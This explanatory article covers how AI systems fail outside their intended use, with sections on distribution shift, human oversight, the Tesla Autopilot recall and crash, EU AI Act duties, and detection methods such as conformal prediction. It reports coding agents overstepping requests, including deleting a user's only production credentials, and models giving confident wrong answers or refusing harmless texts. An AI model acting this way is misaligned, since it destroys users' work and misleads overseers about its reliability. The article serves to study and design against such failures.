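# Designing human-AI interaction for robustness when systems operate outside their intended use

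## What counts as operating outside the intended use?

The makers of an AI system choose its tasks, train a model and test it under the conditions they think likely. The system is then used in conditions that nobody planned for. Much research on this problem tries to make the model cope better. Human-AI interaction design instead covers what the system shows people, when it stops and requests human input, who monitors it, and what those people can do when it goes wrong. Robustness in this sense means that an unplanned situation does not lead to harm, even when the model handles it badly.

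### Intended use, design domain and distribution shift

The intended use of a system is the set of tasks, users and conditions for which its maker designed, tested and described it. For a language model, this description usually appears in a model card, a short document that comes with the model. According to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), the card should name the primary uses, the primary users and their expected expertise, and the uses that are out of scope. *Jais 3* (2026), which documents an openly released Arabic-centred model, gives a typical description. The model is intended for research and for assistant and agentic applications in Arabic and English. Harmful uses are out of scope, as is any use that depends on reliable performance in a third language. The permitted range is still broad, since "assistant applications" could include both a homework helper and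 a tool that sorts patients by urgency. *Jais 3* leaves it to whoever deploys the model to evaluate it for their particular use.

Car engineers define intended use much more tightly. An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, patients, inputs) in which a system should work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the usual wording from SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation, which says the conditions can include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that may operate only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. An engineer can check a domain like that against a map, a clock and a speedometer. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when the conditions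 no longer hold, and then either hand control to a driver or reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as being parked off the road.

Operational design domains have begun to spread beyond driving. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 German specification that defines them for AI on the railways, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending them to general systems that handle text and images. It is unclear how well this can work. Conversation has fewer natural boundaries than driving, and even for driving, nobody can list every situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out.

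Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the data that developers used to build and test a system and the data the system receives in use, whether or not that use is permitted. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines data as in-distribution when the joint probability P(X,Y) of inputs X and correct outputs Y is the same in training and in use, and as out-of-distribution when it differs. In what the paper calls covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for any given input does not. For example, a classifier that learned to recognize dogs from photographs taken on grass might receive a photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, the relation between input and output, P(Y|X), changes as well, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a photograph of a fox.

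Developers estimate a model's average error in use by computing its average error on n test examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model and L is the penalty for a wrong output. With enough examples, the estimate comes close to the true figure, provided that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use. After a shift, a 95% test score still describes performance on the old data but may not match performance in use.

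The training mixtures of large language models are usually opaque, so outsiders can't say exactly which uses they cover, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training on stories without typos and testing on the same kind of story with typos added, a toy setup that nobody can reproduce with a commercial chatbot.

### Permitted but unfamiliar, forbidden but familiar

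An input can be within a system's operational design domain but outside what its model has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector in a car developed for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, so the car has to handle the sign, but the model may not have learned it because only a few training images contained one. To a passenger, the trip would seem ordinary because the car is on a permitted road.

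A request can also fall outside the intended use even when the model's training data covers it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant inside a clinical research platform that is meant only to answer questions about configuration and documentation. A user asks it for a diagnosis. A general language model's training data probably included plenty of medicine, so the answer may well be correct, but it is still out of scope and may breach regulations.

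Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how often models answer questions that are familiar to them but outside their permitted use. They used written instructions to turn open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) into 21 single-purpose assistants, then asked general-knowledge exam questions that the assistants should have refused. Three large models answered about 12% of them on average, ranging from under 1% for Qwen-3 235B to about 30% for Llama-3.3 70B. The small Llama-3.1 8B answered roughly three quarters. The questions came from MMLU, a well-known test set, so software that looks for unfamiliar input would probably not have flagged them. A rule about permitted topics would not help with unfamiliar input such as the rare road sign, so a design with only one of these protections is open to failures that the other would catch.

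### Three routes out of the intended range

A system can end up outside its intended use when conditions change where it is deployed. For example, a blackout can turn off traffic lights across a city, leaving a driverless car without the signals it normally relies on at junctions. Slower changes can have the same effect. Tamang and colleagues mention models of electricity demand that fail as the climate shifts and renewable energy spreads.

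People can also take a system outside its intended use. For example, a company releases a general chatbot for everyday questions and writing, and some users make it their confidant. The model is unchanged, but *The Gold in Bias* (2026) stresses that even an accurate model can become unsafe when people reuse it beyond its intended domain or population. The change in use can be small. Hodge and colleagues describe a hospital robot that used to deal with medical staff and now deals with patients in the same building.

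The interaction itself can also take a system outside its intended use. For example, a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, to explain a piece of code, and the agent rewrites it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against what the agent had done. The agent had gone beyond the request in 10.2% of the episodes, and one of two recurring patterns in these cases was taking a question as permission to edit. The episodes include only behavior that developers noticed and complained about.

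In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged such cases with harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a five-file folder that holds the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four products they tried deleted the credentials. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state what the user had authorised, and in none when it did. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in three agents, which made out-of-scope changes in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 tasks, but in none once the requests stated their scope.

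An agent that follows a written boundary may be respecting it, but Qu and colleagues are sceptical, since the agent may simply be matching the text and no longer inferring limits at all. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so in ordinary work the agent has to infer most limits itself.

This also happens, in a milder form, in ordinary conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that long contexts and multi-turn conversations are difficult distribution shifts in themselves. A chat can therefore move away from the conditions a system was designed for without any obvious change of subject. Someone who confides in a chatbot at least knows what they are using it for, whereas someone whose agent has widened its task may believe it is still doing the original one.

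### Why these failures are often silent

Ordinary software tends to crash or return an error message when it gets an input it cannot handle, whereas a language model returns a fluent paragraph. Operators' error dashboards therefore show nothing unusual when a model's inputs drift. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this problem and a related case from March 2023, in which developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 found that its behaviour had changed without any announced update. The change became known through forum posts after about a week.

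Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small language model that Apple lets outside developers build into apps on its devices. On summarization, its intended task, 86% of its summaries stayed faithful to the source text, the best result of four small models, although it also refused 18% of harmless texts. On factual questions, however, its average stated confidence was about 99 out of 100, and 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong. A confidence signal can be scored by how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence scored 0.47. A classifier that the researchers trained on 15 features a user could see, such as length, hedging and readability, scored 0.55, so those features gave little sign of which answers were wrong.

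A model of that size is weak by 2026 standards, but stronger models share some of the problem. In a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), average stated confidence was almost the same for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol (97.9) and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro (97.8), but the OpenAI model was right 97% of the time and the Google model 84%. Sánchez also tested six leading models on financial questions, once with only the relevant documents and once with those documents buried in a full folder, which is closer to real work. Accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower with the full folder. Four of the models gave more wrong answers there without being forced to answer. The other two often had to answer after their search budget had run out, which was at least a visible sign of difficulty.

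Training partly explains this. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a stated confidence is more generated text, and the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right. Scoring makes this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists this kind of scoring as a root cause of overconfidence.

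A model's stated confidence can still be informative. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave clearly higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong. Two models did better than the human tester on the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. But confidence is harder to get right on unfamiliar inputs than on a quiz. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that estimates that are accurate on the training distribution may break down when inputs differ from that distribution, and that operators rarely have the correct answers they need to check. Users are poorly placed to compensate, since people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, according to a study reported by UC Irvine (2025).

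### Human oversight

If the output carries no sign of failure, somebody has to look for one elsewhere. European law requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but what that involves has stayed vague. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A colleague who happens to spot a mistake does not count as oversight, because a deliberate activity requires somebody to assign the role and train the person for it.

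The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In one of its examples, an AI tool marks possible bleeding in head scans and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The task layer includes the scan, the tool, the radiologist and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer includes the people, tools and rules used to oversee this work, such as a senior radiologist who audits decisions. The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several, so a radiologist who overrules the tool on her own patient is both doing the task and overseeing it.

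That override is real-time oversight, in which someone halts or changes a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people monitor the tool's results over days or weeks, which may reveal failures that are invisible in a single scan. For example, a developer might see that the tool's performance is drifting and retrain it. Gaube and colleagues add a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts.

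Effective oversight can have three goals, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control after the system fails or reaches its limits, and must understand the situation well enough to do so safely. Error detection means finding bad outputs when the system gives no sign that anything is wrong. Synergy requires people to reject bad outputs and accept good ones well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. An overseer who rejected every output would catch all the errors but would not achieve synergy, because the good outputs would be lost too.

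Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which cues must be available and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. A silent failure gives no cue, so even an attentive, skilled overseer cannot detect it. An overseer who does see a problem also needs the authority and a workable way to act, or oversight creates only an illusion of control. Gaube and colleagues applied their proposed framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed gaps such as unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact.

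Oversight is one of several safeguards between an unplanned situation and the harm it could cause. Designers can prevent some of these situations by restricting what the system accepts or does. Where they cannot, the system has to detect that the situation is unfamiliar and request human input before it continues. If it does not, someone has to catch the error. People then correct the error in the case at hand and change the system so that it does not recur. If all of these safeguards fail, limits that apply regardless of the model's output can still contain the damage. Silent failures are troublesome because they get past two safeguards. The system does not detect the problem, so it does not request input, and the person who should catch the error sees nothing unusual.

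## Should a design block such use, warn against it or prepare for it?

A designer who expects people to use a system outside its intended use has three options. A lockout stops the system from running in those conditions. A warning (in a manual, on a label or as an alert) tells people not to use it there but leaves the decision to them. Preparing for such use means accepting that it will happen and building the system to fail safely, for example by capping a car's speed or braking when the driver does not.

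A lockout reduces usefulness the most, because it also blocks the cases in which the system would have worked. It requires little attention from users, but it works only if the system can detect the boundary and users don't find a way around the block. It works best before a trip starts, because if a car crosses the boundary at speed, somebody has to be ready to drive when the system switches off. A warning costs almost nothing, which is probably why there are so many of them, but it works only if people receive it, understand it and follow it for as long as they use the system. Preparing for such use keeps the system available and requires the fewest assumptions about users. But preparation is expensive to build and test, covers only failures that somebody anticipated, and can misfire, as when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the car behind runs into it.

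Most products combine blocking, warning and preparation. Driver assistance is the best case to study because regulators and a jury have both examined Tesla's Autopilot in detail.

### Autopilot on the wrong roads

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system on the SAE scale of driving automation, so the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises at all times. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, unless it is operating with a separate city-streets feature. The owner's manual carried a similar restriction. Drivers could still activate Autopilot on two-lane county roads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary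 Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, proposed a lockout after a fatal Autopilot crash that it began investigating in 2016. It recommended that manufacturers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. It sent the report to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond. Tesla says that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later rejected the recommendation. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB was still asking for better oversight of systems that can run outside their operational design domain.

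NHTSA had closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot without identifying a defect trend. It opened another in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The remaining 467 consisted of 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver had time to avoid or soften, 145 crashes in which the car left the road in low-traction conditions such as rain, and 111 in which it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system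 could do.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) adds timing data for some of the frontal crashes. In 59 of 109 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those at least ten seconds before. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, so the car's monitoring had classified them as attentive. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a permissive system. When a driver nudged the wheel, for instance, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

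These findings do not establish that driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA did not rely on a comparison of crash rates, partly because Tesla's cars mostly send automatic crash reports only when a device such as an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy in about 18% of police-reported crashes. A map-based lockout (a geofence) would not have stopped everything on the list. The low-traction crashes happened in conditions in which Tesla recommended against using the system, but a lockout for those conditions would need to sense how slippery the road is, which a map can't show.

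### The recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had built for the US market with Autosteer. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but it issued a software update as the remedy. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes. The update enlarged the alerts on some models and made monitoring stricter just after a driver engaged Autopilot. It let drivers choose a simpler way of switching the system on and off, which was meant to reduce confusion about which features were active. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the attention checks lost Autopilot for a week. Away from highways, the update made the attention check stricter as the car approached traffic lights or stop signs.

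The recall therefore strengthened the warnings and added a lockout for inattentive drivers, but not one for unsuitable roads. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* told owners that the recall did not disable Autosteer.

NHTSA opened a review of the remedy in April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. It had already counted 20 crashes in updated cars, spread over the same three categories. When its test centre blocked the cabin camera, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA also objected that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse, and its testers found that a driver could change the setting while driving. The 20 crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly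 mileage with and without the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that distribution was not the problem, since almost 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

### The Key Largo crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road near Key Largo, Florida, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road where people often walk and park on the shoulder. Off the highway, Autopilot's cruise control capped the car at 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

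The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described what the three kinds of protection had done before the collision. The manual contained a warning, though the parties dispute whether McGee read it. About a minute before impact, the car displayed a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off with another visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, which was far too late for McGee, who was looking at the floor, to react.

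Autopilot also had a partial lockout, in which a driver who ignored repeated attention warnings got a "strikeout" and lost the feature for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout, had probably reset Autopilot this way, and was one chime away from another strikeout. Tesla had recorded this pattern but did not significantly restrict his use.

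Claims Journal (2026) reports that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled separately with the victims, 67% responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to reverse or reduce the award. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), so the verdict may not stand.

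### Whose problem is predictable misuse?

Tesla argues that the driver caused the crash. In a statement to NPR (2025), it said that McGee was speeding, searching for his phone and overriding the system with his foot, and that he took responsibility. McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have reached for the phone anyway.

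The plaintiffs suing Tesla said its car was defective because it lacked a geofence, a camera that watched the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by business groups supporting Tesla, replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. The claim was that a car with Autopilot needs a geofence, not that every car does, so a manufacturer could reduce its liability by leaving out driver assistance, which would be a bad result if such systems save lives on balance.

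NHTSA and the plaintiffs reply that a manufacturer should design for the way people predictably behave. McGee knew that Autopilot didn't make his car self-driving, but he still expected it to make up for his lapses to some degree, and he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla had reason to know that some drivers expected more, because 47 of 675 drivers in a survey it commissioned in Germany thought the car could drive itself. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" contributed to such expectations, though the plaintiffs' expert on this point had no study showing that the name confused people.

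The design argument seems stronger on two points. First, the 45 mph cap meant that the car already distinguished highways from other roads, so a geofence would have needed little new information in 2019. General Motors had been selling a system restricted to mapped highways, with a camera on the driver, since 2017, which shows that such a design was feasible, though not that it was standard practice. Second, a warning reaches only the person who uses the product. Benavides and Angulo never saw the manual and had no way to follow its advice.

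It is less clear that a geofence would have saved the victims, and a better attention lockout might have done more. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the week-long suspension introduced by the recall would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot that day, although she admitted he might have been distracted even without Autopilot. A strikeout that a driver can clear by parking for a moment is closer to a warning than a lockout. People still stop paying attention after being warned, so a design needs more than warnings when the boundary of intended use is easy to detect and bystanders are at risk.

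### What the EU AI Act asks of designers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this argument law. It places its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and sell it under their own name. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and exam grading, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. These duties mostly don't apply to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle-approval law, so the Act would not have governed Autopilot directly.

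Under Article 3, a system's "intended purpose" is the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements count as evidence of that purpose, so a provider can't easily restrict a product in the manual while promoting a wider use elsewhere. For comparison, before McGee bought his car, Tesla released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

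"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. Providers must first eliminate or reduce these risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain. They must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training, but they cannot rely on a warning for a risk they could have designed away. Article 15 adds a form of preparation by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans.

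Warnings still have a place. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 then requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

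- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The second option lets the provider hand over much of the practical work. Article 26 correspondingly requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, people who know about automation bias can still succumb to it.

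Responsibility can also move when the purpose changes. Under Article 25, a company that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore relieve the original provider of that duty, even if it does little to prevent the use.

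None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until they apply, there will be no enforcement record showing how strictly regulators interpret "technically feasible" or "reasonably foreseeable".

### General-purpose models

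These rules define misuse as a departure from the provider's stated purpose, so they depend on the provider stating one. That works for a tool that reads head scans, but very little counts as misuse when a general-purpose model's stated purpose is as broad as "assistant applications", as it is in *Jais 3*.

The Act's separate duties for providers of such models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document the tasks a model is meant to perform and its acceptable-use policy, and must tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms across the EU. But Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and has no counterpart for models as such. A provider can publish a list of forbidden uses without showing that the model refuses them, and *OffTopicEval* showed how much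 a written restriction can let through in single-purpose assistants. Limits on what an agent can do, enforced outside the model, are more dependable, but they don't restrict the subjects that people bring to a conversation.

The Act also leaves unclear when a general chatbot becomes high-risk merely because its provider knows that customers use it to screen applicants and does not exclude that use. The Act has a larger gap for private individuals. Someone who uses a chatbot for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so when that person starts to rely on it as a therapist, no organisation has to follow the instructions for use or assign anyone to oversee the conversation.

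## How can a system tell that it has left familiar ground?

A driverless car can measure its speed and position, but it has no instrument that shows whether its sign detector has learned the sign ahead. The system has to estimate that from its inputs or outputs. If it misses an unfamiliar case, it carries on and may do harm, while flagging a familiar one leaves somebody to do work that the system could have done. The usual methods compute a number and compare it with a cut-off, and moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

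### Scoring how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data. The developer runs the detector on familiar examples held out from training and sets a cut-off, for instance one that 95% of their scores fall below. In use, the system flags every input that scores higher. With this cut-off, about 5% of familiar inputs will trigger false alarms, as long as they resemble the held-out examples. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches is harder to know, because the developer can't test it on situations that nobody anticipated.

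Many detectors compute their score from a classifier that the developer already has. Some use the classifier's uncertainty. The classifier assigns each class a probability, and if the highest is low, such as 40%, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar. Others use the classifier's internal representation of each image, a long list of numbers called its features. The detector measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

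Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor an input's distance from the training data in feature space measures unfamiliarity. A classifier for cats and dogs may be uncertain because a photo is hard, such as one of a small animal seen from behind. It may also give a fox 98% for "dog" because it can only choose between cat and dog. Distance can mislead too. The features that separate cats from dogs may not capture what makes a fox different, so a fox can land among the dogs. A dog in a raincoat can also land far from other dogs.

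According to Li and colleagues, larger models, more data, combined scores and extra training on outliers do not fix this. Detectors that estimate an input's probability directly, without a classifier, have their own fundamental limits. A detector may still catch gross changes such as a covered lens, but a low score is weak evidence that the system is on familiar ground.

### Declining below a threshold

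A simpler design uses only the model's confidence in its output, without checking whether the input is unfamiliar. The system answers when confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, meaning it declines to answer or act. The share of cases it answers is its coverage.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong when it answers all of them. If it answers only when it is at least 80% confident, it might answer 800 and get 40 wrong. With a threshold of 95%, it might answer 500 and get 10 wrong. Raising the threshold prevents 30 errors but also withholds 270 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and what happens to the cases the system declines.

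Google's eye-screening system in Thailand is a well-documented case of a system declining too often. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system checked the images for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. When the system worked, patients got a result at once. But Mozannar (2022), in the lecture *Human-AI interaction*, says it declined 20% of the images and blames poor lighting, old cameras and too little time to position patients. One nurse said she could still read some of the blurry images.

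Patients with an "ungradable" image had to travel to an ophthalmologist. Before the system arrived, they would have waited for a specialist to read the photo remotely, so the new process was worse for them. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, which spared people unnecessary trips and missed work.

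The threshold itself may not have been wrong. The model might misread a photo that a nurse can read, and where the system did give a grade, it seems to have done well. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a trial with 7,651 Thai patients between 2018 and 2020, found 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease, with specialists checking every image. The main problem was the rule that sent patients with unreadable photos to another clinic. The model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings, according to Google.

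### Getting a confidence from a language model

A classifier produces a confidence score as part of its normal output. Designers often get one from a language model by asking for it, but the answer can be nearly useless. In Sánchez's chart quiz, for example, models reported equal confidence even though their accuracy differed.

Designers can also ask a model the same question many times, varying the prompt slightly, and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. If 18 of 20 match, the confidence is 90%. This catches errors that vary between attempts, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tried the method with 20 prompts on a language model that planned a robot's actions. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct action, so that action got a confidence of zero. Using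 20 prompts also takes 20 times as much computation as using one.

The best current models recall facts much better than older ones, but they differ a lot in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining when they lack the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalize declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. This means that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, compared with 4% of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate doesn't make a model useful, though. The tiny LFM3-1.7B ranked third on this measure with 8%, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

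Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and it depends on the population as well as the model. When a model states 90% confidence, it might be right 90% of the time at one hospital but only 70% of the time at another. A developer can rescale the confidence scores for the new hospital, but only by using cases from there whose correct answers are known.

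### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need the model's confidence to be accurate. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set leaves out the right one. The model only has to give some confidence f(x, y) to each possible answer y for an input x. The procedure, as Ren and colleagues use it, is as follows:

1. Collect N calibration cases with known right answers, none of them from the model's training data.
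2. Give each case the score s = 1 − f(x, y), where y is the right answer. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
3. Choose an error target ε, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For a new case, put every answer with a confidence of at least 1 − q into the set.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, step 3 gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the set for a new case contains every answer with at least 28% confidence. Say a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives 51% to the plastic bowl and 38% to the metal one, both are in the set and the robot should ask. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that 93%, the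 set would contain only that answer and the robot could go ahead.

The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε. It relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case come from the same source in no special order. The new case also has a score, although nobody knows it yet because nobody knows the right answer. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 90/100 it ranks 90th or lower, and then it is no higher than the threshold, so the right answer is in the set. (Ties can only help.)

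This argument holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be larger. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain option letters, the system still reached the target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

However, the 90% is an average over both cases and possible calibration sets. The prediction sets could meet it while containing the right answer in 97% of common cases and 55% of rare ones. With one particular calibration set of 99 cases, the true rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and a slightly stricter internal target so that the rate they wanted would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

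### What happens when the population changes

Suppose the robot moves to a home with objects and habits that the calibration cases didn't cover. The threshold is still 0.72, but the right action now gets at least 28% confidence in only 60 of 100 cases. The sets therefore leave it out 40% of the time, four times the stated rate.

The robot may not ask for help more often, either. If the model gives 95% to a wrong action, the set contains only that action and the robot carries it out. An overall average can hide these failures. If the set contains the right action in 90% of familiar cases but only 60% of new ones, and a fifth of cases are new, the overall rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, which looks close to the target. The guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar cases, where a designer would most want it, because the threshold is set using calibration cases that don't resemble them.

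Statisticians have proposed several repairs, such as giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new population. Suppose 10 of the 99 calibration photos for an eye-screening system are dark, but half the photos in a new clinic are. Each dark photo then gets a weight of about 5 and each bright one about 0.56. The threshold moves to the score at which the running total of weights reaches 90%, with some weight set aside for the new case. *WQLCP* (2025) develops a weighted, adaptive version of conformal prediction for shifted data.

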